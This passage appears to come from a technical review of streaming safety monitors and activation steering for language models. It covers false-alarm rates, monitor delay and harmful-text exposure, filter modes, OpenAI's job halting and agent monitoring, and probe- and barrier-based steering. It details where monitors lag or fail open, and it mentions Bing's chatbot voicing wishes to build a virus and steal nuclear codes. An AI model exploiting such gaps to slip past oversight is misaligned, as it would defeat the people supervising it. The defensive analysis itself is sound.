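Here $\tilde y$ is a possible continuation, $\Vert$ joins it to the prefix, and $O$ is a safety judge's score for the completed response, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over likely continuations. Nobody can list them all, so the researchers sample 16 for each prefix, four from each of four Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. One of Qwen's classifiers scores the completed responses, and the average becomes the training target:

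$$\hat v_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{m=1}^{16}O\left(x,\,y_{\le t}\,\Vert\,\tilde y^{(m)}\right).$$

If the judge gives 12 of the 16 continuations a score of 1 and the other four a score of 0, the target is 0.75. At the last token there is nothing left to predict, so the target is the correct label for the response. Sixteen samples are enough to recognise a high risk but not a low one. A prefix with a 1% chance of ending in harm gets a target of zero about 85% of the time, although training the monitor on many similar prefixes can partly correct for this.

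Another option is to give every prefix the label of the finished response. Kavumba and colleagues say Anthropic's streaming classifier was trained this way, and they object that this would mark openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever they began a harmful response. Averaging over continuations avoids the problem, since most responses that begin with "The" are harmless.

Generating and judging the continuations takes a lot of compute, but it happens only during training. In use, StreamGuard reads each new token and produces a score directly. It stops the response after two scores in a row above 0.5.

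Kavumba and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter versions of StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream on the 813 unsafe responses that Qwen had used. They counted an alarm as on time if it came before the end of the sentence that annotators had marked. This is more generous than Qwen's measure because an alarm in an earlier sentence also counts.

| Result | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
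| On time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Late | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Missed | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| Harmless responses flagged, in a separate test | 4.5% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard missed about 40 responses, compared with about 64 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The last row covers harmless responses that share many words with harmful ones, and StreamGuard flagged no more of these than Qwen3Guard-Stream did. This comparison is essential because a monitor that stopped every response at the first token would be on time in all 813 cases.

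However, the comparison is limited because annotators marked the first sentence in 91% of the test cases, according to a footnote in the paper. A monitor could therefore score 91% without catching harm that appears later, and it might do so largely by judging the request. The 1-billion-parameter StreamGuard was on time in 92.9% of cases, about the same as the version eight times its size, which also suggests that the timing test is fairly easy. The test provides little evidence about responses like the one on poaching, where forecasting ought to help most.

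The training has a similar bias. To save money, the researchers computed targets at close intervals near the start of long responses and at wider intervals after that. They found the spacing made little difference, but measured its effect on timing with the same 813 responses.

### What a thousand checks cost

False alarms add up when a monitor checks every token, as they do when an agent screens many documents. If the monitor wrongly flags harmless text with probability $f=0.0001$ at each check, and the errors are independent, about 9.5% of harmless 1,000-token responses will trigger at least one false alarm. If 1 response in 10,000 were harmful and the monitor caught them all, only about 1 in 950 of the responses it stopped would be harmful. To keep false alarms to 0.1% of 1,000-token responses, the error rate per token would have to be about one in a million.

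Requiring two alarms in a row seems to solve this if false alarms are independent. A response of 1,000 tokens has 999 pairs of neighbouring tokens, each with a $0.0001^2$ chance of two false alarms, so the total chance is about 0.001%.

But errors on neighbouring tokens are unlikely to be independent. A 301-token prefix differs from the 300-token prefix before it by only one token, so whatever misled the monitor at token 300 is usually still there at token 301. In the next table, the average stays at one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, and only the probability that one false alarm is immediately followed by another changes.

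| Chance that the next token also triggers an alarm | Responses with any false alarm | Responses with two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent) | 9.5% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 95% | 0.51% | 0.48% |

Clustering concentrates the same number of false alarms in fewer harmless responses. It also makes the two-in-a-row rule much less useful. The rule removes nearly all false alarms when they are independent, but when they come in runs averaging 20 tokens, as in the last row, it spares only about one in 20 of the responses that would otherwise be stopped.

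*PGuard* (2026), a monitor that reads the main model's activations, provides some evidence of clustering. In versions that keep a running summary of earlier tokens, over 95% of flagged samples stayed above a score of 0.5 for at least 20 consecutive tokens, and about 93% did so for at least 50. In versions that judge each position separately, 60% to 69% did so for at least 50 tokens. These samples came from a safety benchmark and include correct alarms, so the figures don't directly show how false alarms behave. Still, a running summary is likely to prolong false alarms as well as correct ones.

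Delay-$k$ has a different weakness because it counts all alarms so far, and that count can only rise as the response gets longer. If a monitor stops at the second alarm, false alarms are independent, and $f$ is again 0.0001, it would stop about 0.5% of harmless responses at 1,000 tokens but 26% at 10,000. The two-in-a-row rule would stop only 0.01% at 10,000 tokens. A designer who uses delay-$k$ for long responses should probably raise $k$ with length or count only recent alarms.

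Setting the threshold for the whole response is more reliable than setting it for each check. The designer runs the monitor on many harmless responses and records the highest score each one reaches. If the target is a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold is the score that only 1% of these maximums exceed. The designer doesn't have to assume that the checks are independent, because the maximums already reflect any clustering. But the sample must resemble real traffic, including in length, since a longer response has more chances to reach a high score.

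*Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026) describes this method for detecting AI-generated video, along with a more general one for scores that can fall as well as rise. The general method tracks a quantity $E_t$ that works like a gambler's stake. The gambler starts with 1 and repeatedly bets that the content is harmful, at odds that are fair or worse if it is harmless. A result called Ville's inequality then gives

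$$P\left(\sup_t E_t\ge\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)\le\alpha$$

for harmless content, where $\sup_t E_t$ is the highest value the stake ever reaches. Stopping when the stake reaches 100 therefore produces false alarms on at most 1% of harmless responses, regardless of how often the monitor checks. The hard part is setting fair odds, which requires a good model of how the scores behave on harmless text.

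Actual false-positive rates vary a lot with the traffic. *PGuard* reports tests on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 0.12% of responses in Alpaca and 1.94% in WildChat. The 7-billion-parameter Streaming Content Monitor flagged 1.48% and 9.06%. The benchmark counts every flag as a false positive, although a few of the WildChat conversations may have been harmful.

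As with input classifiers, a slower second check can remove many of these false alarms. In one test on Alpaca, *PGuard* flagged 0.215% of responses. A separate reasoning model reviewed only those, which reduced the share blocked to 0.056%.

### Forecasting as predictive control

Engineers use a similar idea called model predictive control. A predictive heating controller simulates the next few hours under several heating plans and picks the one that keeps the house closest to 21 °C. It follows that plan for only a few minutes, then measures the temperature and plans again, so new measurements keep correcting its forecast.

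StreamGuard also forecasts from what it has measured, and updates its forecast at every token. But it evaluates only one plan, letting the model continue, and compares the predicted harm with a threshold. It also can't learn from its own false alarms in use. A heating controller that predicts too much cold will soon measure a room that is too warm, but once a monitor stops a response, there is no ending left to check. A developer could estimate how many stops were false alarms by letting a random sample of stopped responses finish out of users' sight, then asking reviewers to judge them.

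As in any predictive controller, the model limits how good the forecast can be. Kavumba and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard with different targets, changing either the models that wrote the continuations or the method for combining the scores.

| Training target | On time | Missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over four models' continuations | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
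| Continuations from Llama 3 8B only | 93.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Continuations from Qwen2.5 7B only | 85.9% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| Most harmful continuation instead of the average | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Least harmful continuation instead of the average | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Switching from Llama's continuations to Qwen's lowered the on-time rate by almost eight percentage points. Using the most harmful continuation made the monitor quicker but increased false alarms by about half. All these monitors read the same kind of text, so the differences come from what they were trained to predict would come next.

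In a product, StreamGuard may monitor a model other than the four that wrote the continuations, and different models can continue the same prefix to very different endings. For instance, the Llama 2 model in the earlier prefilling experiments recovered from harmful openings far more often after extra training. A forecast based on the original version would stop many responses that the retrained version would have turned into refusals. A designer should therefore sample continuations from the model in the product, and retrain or at least retest the monitor when that model changes.

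A monitor would stop some harmless responses even if its forecasts were perfect. Suppose $V$ is the exact probability that the finished response will be harmful, and the monitor stops the response as soon as $V$ reaches 0.5. Up to half of the responses it stops would have been harmless. Raising the threshold to 0.85 lowers that limit to 15%, but the monitor then waits longer, and the harm may begin before it stops the response.

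A perfect forecast would at least avoid the problem of repeated checks. Its expected next value equals its current value, so Ville's inequality applies to it too. If $V_0$ is the risk before the first token, the chance that the forecast ever reaches a threshold $\lambda$ is at most $V_0/\lambda$. For a request with a 1% risk and a threshold of 0.5, that chance is at most 2%, whether the monitor checks ten times or 10,000. Real forecasts contain errors that this bound doesn't cover, so a designer still has to measure false alarms over whole responses.

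Forecasting can also prevent unnecessary stops. In *FreoStream*, Wang and colleagues add a second model to the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream and run it only after an alarm. This second model writes a short prediction of the rest of the response, reasons about the whole response, and gives its own verdict. The system stops the response only if both models classify it as unsafe.

They tested it on four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, with GPT-4o writing the answers. The average share of harmless answers blocked fell from 28.4% to 7.2%. When they removed the prediction step and kept their other changes, the share rose back to 28.7%. With DeepSeek-R1 writing the answers, blocking fell from 19.4% to 9.4%.

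Because the second model can only cancel alarms, it can't catch anything the first one misses, and it may release a harmful response by mistake. In the GPT-4o tests, jailbreaks succeeded 12.5% of the time with the prediction step and 12.0% without it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of its predictions and they haven't yet tested it on a broad range of real conversations or on longer texts.

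## Budgeting delay and deciding what the user sees meanwhile

A streaming monitor always acts a little late because the model keeps generating text while the monitor waits for enough to judge, judges it and stops the response. A designer can shorten this delay or hide it from the user.

### What dead time does to a control loop

Feedback can't correct a disturbance that begins and ends within the dead time, the delay before a correction takes effect, however good the sensor is. If a shower runs cold for two seconds and the tap takes five seconds to have any effect, turning the tap doesn't help, because the cold water has passed before warmer water arrives. A harmful sentence can easily finish before a monitor reacts. A model that writes 80 tokens a second finishes a 16-token sentence in 0.2 seconds, so a monitor that needs 0.4 seconds can only prevent what comes after that sentence.

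Dead time also makes strong corrections risky. Suppose the water is 1 °C too cold, and once a second somebody adjusts the tap in response to the temperature two seconds earlier. If $e_t$ is the error after $t$ seconds and $K$ is the share of the old error that each adjustment removes, then

$$e_{t+1}=e_t-K\,e_{t-2}.$$

With $K=1$, the errors run 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4. After ten seconds the water is 4 °C too cold, and the swings keep growing. Without the delay, the same gain would have removed the whole error in one step. With $K=0.5$, the swings die out, because the gain is below the limit of about 0.62 for this delay.

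Controls that keep adjusting can oscillate like this, but a monitor that only stops a response can't, because it acts once. Oscillation can also happen slowly, when staff retune a filter. If they change the threshold every month in response to complaints about an older version, they may well alternate between blocking too much and too little.

The Bode sensitivity integral is a more general result about how feedback affects disturbances of different frequencies, from slow drifts to rapid vibrations. If the loop and its parts are stable and the loop's gain falls off quickly enough at high frequencies, its reductions at some frequencies and its amplifications at others add up to zero on a logarithmic scale. Making the loop better at resisting slow disturbances therefore makes it worse at resisting others. Dead time limits the range of frequencies the loop can handle, which tends to concentrate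 the amplification in a narrower band with a higher peak.

The proof covers linear systems, and a language model with a monitor isn't one. Text has no obvious equivalent of frequency, and a stricter filter doesn't have to cause a matching amount of harm elsewhere. The integral is only an analogy, but it's a good reason to ask what a faster monitor makes worse.

### Calculating exposure

A monitor's delay has three parts: waiting for enough text, running the check, and carrying out the stop. If the monitor checks every $N$ tokens, the model writes $v$ tokens a second, a check takes $C$ seconds and a stop takes $S$ seconds, then immediate display exposes at most about

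$$N+v(C+S)$$

harmful tokens. Suppose that the model writes 80 tokens a second, and that the monitor checks every 20 tokens and takes 150 milliseconds each time. In the worst case, the harmful passage starts at the beginning of a 20-token chunk. The chunk takes 250 milliseconds to fill, and the model writes another 12 tokens during the check. If the stop itself is instant, the reader sees up to about 32 harmful tokens, or roughly 24 English words. When the passage starts at a random point in the chunk, the average is about 22 tokens.

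These figures assume that the monitor detects the harm at its first opportunity. If it needs a second chunk to detect the harm, or if the designer requires two alarms in a row, the worst case rises to 52 tokens.

If the monitor runs one check at a time, checking more often helps only up to a point. The model writes 12 tokens during each check, so checking every 12 tokens lowers the worst case to 24. At shorter intervals the checks form a queue, and the delay grows until the response ends. A queue also forms if the company switches to a faster model. At 160 tokens a second, 20 tokens take only 125 milliseconds, so each check puts the monitor another 25 milliseconds behind. After 1,000 tokens it is 1.25 seconds behind, which adds 200 tokens to the exposure. Running several checks at once avoids the queue, but the reader still sees whatever the model writes during a check.

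Holding text back removes this exposure but delays the first words by about 0.4 seconds, while the first chunk fills and passes its check. After that the delay hardly grows, because the model writes the next chunk while the monitor checks the previous one. The table compares the options for a 1,000-token response, excluding the time the model takes to start writing.

| Arrangement | First words appear | Response complete | Most harmful tokens shown from the chunk that triggers the alarm onwards |
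|---|---|---|---|
| Show text immediately | At once | 12.5 s | About 32 |
| Hold each chunk back while the model continues | 0.4 s | 12.7 s | 0 |
| Hold each chunk back and pause the model | 0.4 s | 20 s | 0 |
| Check only the finished response | 12.7 s | 12.7 s | 0 |

The zeros don't include harm that the monitor misses or earlier chunks that looked harmless at the time, and both still reach the reader. If the purpose of a set of instructions becomes clear only in the fifth chunk, the first four are already on the screen. Checking the finished response before showing it avoids that problem, but the reader sees a blank screen for more than 12 seconds.

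Models write much faster than people read, so a product could compromise by displaying text more slowly than the model generates it. A model generating 80 tokens a second produces about 60 words a second, while most adults read around four. The product could display 20 tokens a second, which is still faster than anyone reads closely. Five seconds into the response, the reader would have 100 tokens on the screen, while the monitor could use nearly 400 to decide whether those 100 are safe. The slower display would annoy people who skim or only want to copy a block of code, so it suits conversation better than programming.

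### A buffer of one sentence

Checking at fixed intervals often cuts a sentence in half, which makes it hard to judge. SentGuard, the monitor from Yu and colleagues, instead checks text sentence by sentence. A buffer collects tokens until punctuation marks the end of a sentence, and SentGuard then judges the request together with everything written so far. Meanwhile, the model writes the next sentence into the buffer. The product displays a sentence only after it has passed.

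Yu and colleagues estimated the delay from this overlap by replaying responses as simulated streams. The average response had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds to a response. Letting the model continue added only 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, because all but the last check finished while the model was still writing. At 320 tokens a second, the checks fell behind and the added delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

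Those chunks averaged only ten tokens, and the simulation treated them all as the same length. At 80 tokens a second, a reader would wait about 0.16 seconds for a ten-token opening sentence but more than half a second for one of 40 tokens. A table or a piece of code can run for hundreds of tokens without a full stop, so a product would also need a maximum chunk length.

Across five benchmarks, SentGuard found 90.5% of unsafe responses within their first two sentences, with a streaming false-positive rate of 7.41%. On the same benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream found an average of 69.6%, with a false-positive rate of 9.3%. SentGuard has 4 billion parameters, so its advantage doesn't come from size. On one benchmark, training on partial responses raised the share found within two sentences from 61% to 89%.

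The 90.5% only approximates how often the buffer keeps unsafe text from readers. SentGuard caught about 80% of unsafe responses at the first sentence and about another 10% at the second, after the first had already gone out. That first sentence may have been harmless, but the metric doesn't show whether it was, because it counts from the start of the response rather than the start of the harm.

The false-positive rate also varied from 4.49% on one benchmark to 15.20% on another. At the average rate, a product would interrupt about one safe response in 13. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, which contains fewer sensitive requests.

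Stopping early also saves computation. SentGuard saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe response, depending on the benchmark, with the largest savings where harmful answers would have run longest. At 80 tokens a second, 451 tokens is more than five seconds of generation. Stopping early saves nothing on safe responses, so in most products the savings would offset only a small part of the computation used for checking.

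### Synchronous and asynchronous filters

Companies that sell access to models let their customers make the same choice between a synchronous filter, which holds text back until it has checked it, and an asynchronous filter, which checks text already on its way to the reader. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes both modes for Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for OpenAI's models. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes them for Amazon Bedrock, and NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes them for NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that developers add to their own software.

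| Service | Default when streaming | Warning about showing text first |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Hold back | Harmful text may appear before the stop; developers should be ready to redact it |
| Amazon Bedrock | Hold back | Inappropriate text may appear until the scan finishes; the filter can't mask sensitive information |
| NeMo Guardrails | Show first | The user has already received the text when a check blocks it |

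Microsoft guarantees that its asynchronous filter will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is roughly 250 tokens, almost eight times the worst case calculated above. In one of Microsoft's sample logs, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the service starts sending them, then stops for protected material at a check that covers almost 1,000 characters. Microsoft recommends the synchronous mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and suggests the asynchronous mode for internal development tools and creative writing. It warns that text flagged late may fall outside its Customer Copyright Commitment, its promise to defend customers against copyright claims.

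Amazon restricts masking to the synchronous mode because the filter can replace a phone number with a placeholder only before the text is sent. Products that handle personal data therefore have a strong reason to stay with that mode, even if their users would like faster replies.

The interval between checks matters as much as the mode. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default interval of 50 characters, or about 12 tokens, for agents on Bedrock. NeMo Guardrails checks 200 tokens at a time by default. Its default mode shows text before checking it, so a user can see a full chunk of harmful text before the check begins. If the developer holds text back until it has been checked, the first words take at least 2.5 seconds to appear when the model generates 80 tokens a second.

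Smaller chunks would shorten that wait, but NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* notes that chunks of 128 tokens may miss violations that cross from one chunk to the next. To reduce the problem, the toolkit includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk in each check. A check at the default settings therefore covers 250 tokens, which may be too few to recognise harm that builds up over several paragraphs. Checking chunk by chunk keeps partial outputs from exposing unsafe content only if the developer holds the text back until it has been checked. The article suggests that chunked checking provides this protection, but its example sends text before checking it. NVIDIA acknowledges that the developer's own software then has to deal with any objectionable text already sent.

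Redaction helps only if nobody has read the text. In February 2023, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot about its darkest wishes. The reply included engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes. A generic error then replaced the message, but Roose had already read it and later described it in his column. Redaction has even less effect when the recipient is a program that has stored the text or acted on it, or when a voice assistant has read it aloud.

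### Halting a job

Delays are much longer in the systems that AI companies use to supervise their own research models. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. At 80 tokens a second, one model can write 2,800 tokens in that time, and a job may run many copies of the model at once.

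Those 35 seconds cover only carrying out the stop, which is the last part of the delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gave targets for the earlier parts. Probes check every token and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

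If each stage took its full time, a single model could write about 290,000 tokens before it stopped, with only 1% of them written during the halt. A faster halt would make little difference, whereas a rule that pauses the job during the investigation could stop the model half an hour sooner. OpenAI has since adopted a rule like this for at least one kind of event. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the system now pauses the work automatically if a research model reaches the internet. False alarms also interrupt the work, which is easier to accept in research than in a product with customers waiting.

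OpenAI also built Control Room to stop model output if Control Room itself goes down. Designers of much smaller filters must also decide what happens when a check crashes or takes too long. If the product releases the text anyway, it keeps working during a fault, but an attacker who can overload the filter gets unchecked answers.

### Checking actions before they run

An agent can do irreversible damage in far fewer than 2,800 tokens. A command that deletes a database or sends a payment may take 30 tokens to write and a fraction of a second to run. An asynchronous monitor can prevent an action only if the action takes longer than the monitor's total delay, and many consequential actions finish sooner than that.

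OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously and can stop a conversation when it finds a possible problem. An action may already be complete by then, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep other safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

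Whether the service can stop the agent also depends on how the developer's software connects to the model. The service can block further steps with some types of connection but can only send an alert with others, and it doesn't cover requests through OpenAI's Chat Completions interface. An alert that marks a request as paused confirms only that the service registered a block, so the developer still has to check whether the agent stopped. OpenAI also tells developers not to retry a blocked workflow automatically, since a retry could repeat the action that caused the alert.

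Checking actions before they run adds an acceptable delay if the designer reserves it for the actions that need it. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to complete a task, and five of them are irreversible. A 150-millisecond check before each of those five adds less than a second. Human approval at two minutes per step adds ten minutes, whereas approving all 200 steps would take almost seven hours, and the person would probably stop reading the requests carefully. The other 195 steps can run under an asynchronous monitor, because someone can still reverse them if the monitor raises an alarm late.

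The check has to cover the exact action that will run. If a person approves a payment and the agent can still change the amount or the recipient, the approval gives little protection. The software should store the approved details and use only those.

A product can also make some actions reversible for a short time. If an email program waits 30 seconds before sending a message, the monitor has 30 seconds to stop it. That is long enough for a monitor with a delay of 0.4 seconds, but too short for a halt that can take 35 seconds or for staff who have half an hour to decide whether to order one.

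## Steering the model by a fixed push or by a measured error

A monitor that stops a response leaves the user with a partial answer or none. Activation steering instead changes the model's activations before it produces the next token, to steer the response in a safer direction while letting it continue. An engineer can apply a fixed push chosen in advance or a correction based on a measurement of the current activation.

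### A fixed push

The usual tool is a steering vector. To make a model less toxic, for example, an engineer runs it on a set of toxic texts and a set of harmless ones and records the activations at some layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$r=\bar h_{\text{harmless}}-\bar h_{\text{toxic}}.$$

When the model is in use, the software adds this vector to the activation $h$ at every token, at a fixed strength $\alpha$:

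$$h'=h+\alpha r.$$

The method needs no retraining and adds almost no delay. It is feedforward for the individual response because the engineer measured only the example texts, not the response itself. A polite reply therefore gets the same push as an abusive one.

A strength that suits one input may be too weak for another. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Out, Bias In*, prove a version of this for diffusion language models, which predict each token several times before settling on it. Let $p_t$ be the probability of the answer the engineer wants at prediction $t$. Their simplified linear model is

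$$p_t=\gamma p_{t-1}+k\alpha+d,$$

where $\gamma$ is how much of the previous probability carries over, $k$ is how strongly the input responds to steering, and $d$ is its pull towards the model's usual answer. At a constant strength, the probability settles at $(k\alpha+d)/(1-\gamma)$. Reaching a target $p^*$ therefore requires a strength of at least

$$\alpha^*=\frac{(1-\gamma)p^*-d}{k}.$$

Each input has its own minimum strength for reaching the target. Suppose the target is 0.9 and $\gamma=0.5$. An input with $k=0.1$ and $d=0.25$ needs a strength of 2, while one with $k=0.05$ and $d=0.05$ needs 8. If the model writes nonsense at any strength above 6, no constant works for both, and the second, more resistant input reaches at most 0.7 at usable strengths. One constant could still serve every input if all the minimums were below 6.

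Steering methods that use a fixed direction can do too little or too much. In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested several of them against attacks on small models. Adding a steering vector made almost no difference for Ministral-8B, where attacks succeeded 51.3% of the time with it and 51.2% without. Directional ablation, which removes the part of the activation that lies along a chosen direction, cut the success of adaptive attacks on Gemma-2-9B from 70% to 32%. But the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 74% to 50%, and the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 28% to 43%.

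### A correction that acts only outside a band

Steering by feedback needs a sensor. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a method that uses a linear probe, whose reading is

$$\zeta=w^\top h+c.$$

Engineers fit the weights $w$ and the offset $c$ to labelled examples, so that $\zeta$ measures something like toxicity. They also choose an allowed band, from $\zeta_{\min}$ to $\zeta_{\max}$. The software then adds the smallest correction $u$ that brings the reading into the band:

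$$u=\begin{cases}(\zeta_{\max}-\zeta)\,\dfrac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2} & \text{if }\zeta>\zeta_{\max},\\[2mm](\zeta_{\min}-\zeta)\,\dfrac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2} & \text{if }\zeta<\zeta_{\min},\\[2mm]0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The shortest way to change the reading is to move along $w$, so the correction must be $sw$ for some number $s$. Adding $sw$ changes the reading by $s\lVert w\rVert^2$, so $s$ must be the gap divided by $\lVert w\rVert^2$.

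Real activations have thousands of components, but two are enough to show how this works. Let $w=(3,4)$ and $c=0$, so $\lVert w\rVert^2=25$, and let the band run from 0 to 5. The activation $(2,1)$ has a reading of $3\times2+4\times1=10$, which is 5 too high. The correction is

$$\frac{5-10}{25}(3,4)=(-0.6,\,-0.8).$$

The new activation is $(1.4,\,0.2)$, and its reading is $4.2+0.8=5$. The activation has moved a distance of 1. Lowering only the first component would also bring the reading to 5, but it would move the activation a distance of 1.67.

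Suppose an engineer tuned a fixed push on that activation and then applied it to two others.

| Activation | Reading without steering | Reading after the fixed push $(-0.6,-0.8)$ | Band correction | Reading after the band correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,\,1)$ | 10 | 5 | $(-0.6,\,-0.8)$ | 5 |
| $(1,\,0.25)$ | 4 | −1 | None | 4 |
| $(4,\,2)$ | 20 | 15 | $(-1.8,\,-2.4)$ | 5 |

The fixed push moves the harmless activation out of the band and leaves the worst one at three times the limit. The band correction does not move the harmless activation, and it moves the worst one three times as far as the first.

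The software repeats the correction at each layer the engineer has chosen, because later layers can push the reading out of the band again. Each correction is the smallest possible at its own layer, but a small change at an earlier layer might have made several later ones unnecessary. Amo Alonso and Pavone suggest coordinating the layers as a next step. They report that the method made Llama-3-8B's text less negative and kept it about as natural as before.

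### Moving each token to a target

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used a similar approach to make models more honest. They trained a probe on 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The model answered each one under two system prompts, one telling it to report truthfully and the other to deflect. The probe learned a direction $\hat v$ that separates the two kinds of answer, and a threshold $m$ between them.

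For each token, the software computes the projection $\rho=h^\top\hat v$, which is how far the activation lies in the honest direction. If $\rho$ is at or above $m$, nothing happens. Otherwise the software applies one of two corrections:

- Steering to a target projection moves the token to a fixed point $s$, chosen from the range typical of honest answers: $h'=h+(s-\rho)\hat v$.
- Steering to a mirror projection reflects the token across the threshold: $h'=h+2(m-\rho)\hat v$. A strength setting can make this movement larger or smaller.

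Suppose $m=0$ and $s=2$. The target method moves a token at −3 to 2, while the mirror method moves it to 3. For a borderline token at −0.1, the target method still moves it to 2, but the mirror method moves it only to 0.1. The target method therefore makes a large change even where the probe gives the weakest evidence that anything is wrong.

Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that encouraged dishonesty or coldness towards distressed users, then compared both corrections with a fixed push. At their best settings, all three methods restored much of the lost honesty and compassion while keeping the text coherent. They differed more in their side effects on general ability. The fixed push lowered scores on all three tests, while the mirror method preserved them best.

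The target method also made Llama less capable when the researchers used it to steer the model towards honesty. Activations from ordinary questions often fell near or below the honesty threshold, so the software corrected text that had nothing to do with lying. Such a correction is like a false positive, except that the user gets a worse answer instead of a refusal and may not notice.

The fixed push had another drawback in longer conversations, which a test of single replies would not have shown. Over five turns of questions about a concealed mistake, and ten turns with a distressed user, the fixed push caused the most repetition and the mirror method the least. Replies to the distressed user also became less coherent under the fixed push as the conversation went on.

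The honesty direction also worked beyond the prompts that produced it. On MASK, a standard honesty benchmark, the target method raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 81.2%. Training on risky financial data had made another copy of the model less honest, with a score of 46.2%. Steering this copy with the original model's direction raised its score to 79.4%. An input filter couldn't have corrected it, because the problem was in the copy's weights, not in the request.

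A probe can still misread text unlike its training examples. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* that several strong steering methods improved truthfulness but substantially lowered scores on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Some of those methods already adapted to the current activation, so measuring the activation isn't enough to prevent these drops.

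Their own method, COBRAS, adjusts both the direction and the strength of the push. It multiplies the strength by

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{2\kappa\cos\theta}},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the activation and the desired direction, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the strength changes. With $\kappa=2$, an activation that points partly the right way ($\cos\theta=0.5$) gets 12% of the full strength, and one that points equally far the wrong way gets 88%.

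COBRAS also compares the prompt's activation with its training examples and weakens or switches off steering if the prompt is unfamiliar. This gate is feedforward because it depends only on the prompt, while the steering strength is set by feedback because it depends on each token's activation. Together they largely preserved the models' scores on unrelated tasks. The gate makes sense for improving helpfulness but is riskier as a defence, because an attacker's disguised prompt may be unfamiliar and so switch the steering off.

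### Barriers around a safe region

Control engineers use control barrier functions to keep a system inside a safe region. A barrier function $b(h)$ is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. If $\dot b$ is the rate at which $b$ changes, the controller must ensure that

$$\dot b\ge-\beta\,b(h).$$

Suppose $b$ is a car's distance from a wall and $\beta=0.5$ per second. At 10 metres the car may approach at up to 5 metres a second, but at 1 metre it may approach at only half a metre a second. The speed limit falls as the car gets closer, so the car never hits the wall. If $b$ is already negative, the rule requires $b$ to rise.

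Tran and colleagues apply this rule to language models in a method called BarrierSteer. They treat the change in activation from one token to the next as movement. When the next activation would have a negative $b$, the software replaces the model's movement with the closest one that satisfies the rule. Suppose the barrier reading was 0.5 at the last token and would fall to −1 at the next. With $\beta=0.01$, the reading must instead rise by at least $0.01\times1$, so the software moves it to about 0.51. If the previous reading was already negative, such a small $\beta$ brings it back to zero only gradually.

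Their barriers are small neural networks, so the boundary of the safe region can curve. The training data labels every token of a harmful response as unsafe, even those in a harmless opening. Kavumba and colleagues' objection to this kind of labelling in streaming monitors applies here too.

A product usually has to prevent several kinds of harm. If each has its own barrier $b_i$, BarrierSteer combines them as

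$$B(h)=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_i e^{-\kappa b_i(h)},$$

where a larger $\kappa$ brings $B$ closer to the lowest of the separate readings. The sum is at least as large as its largest term, so $B$ can never exceed the lowest reading. Keeping $B$ above zero therefore keeps every barrier above zero.

Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers for different categories of harm and tested them on Qwen2-1.5B. Without steering, the model gave harmful answers 22.77% of the time. A single barrier reduced this to 4.74% on average, and all 14 together to 0.86%. With linear probes instead of neural networks, the rate was 2.89%.

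The size and direction of the correction mattered as well as its timing. In another test, the researchers used the barrier only to decide when to apply a fixed push or directional ablation, and both versions did much worse against attacks than BarrierSteer. BarrierSteer took 2.4 milliseconds for each token it corrected, while an earlier method that searched for each correction step by step took 191 milliseconds.

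The strength $\beta$ determines how much ability the model loses. The next table gives results for Qwen2-1.5B.

| Strength $\beta$ | Standard attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | MMLU score | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.9% | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
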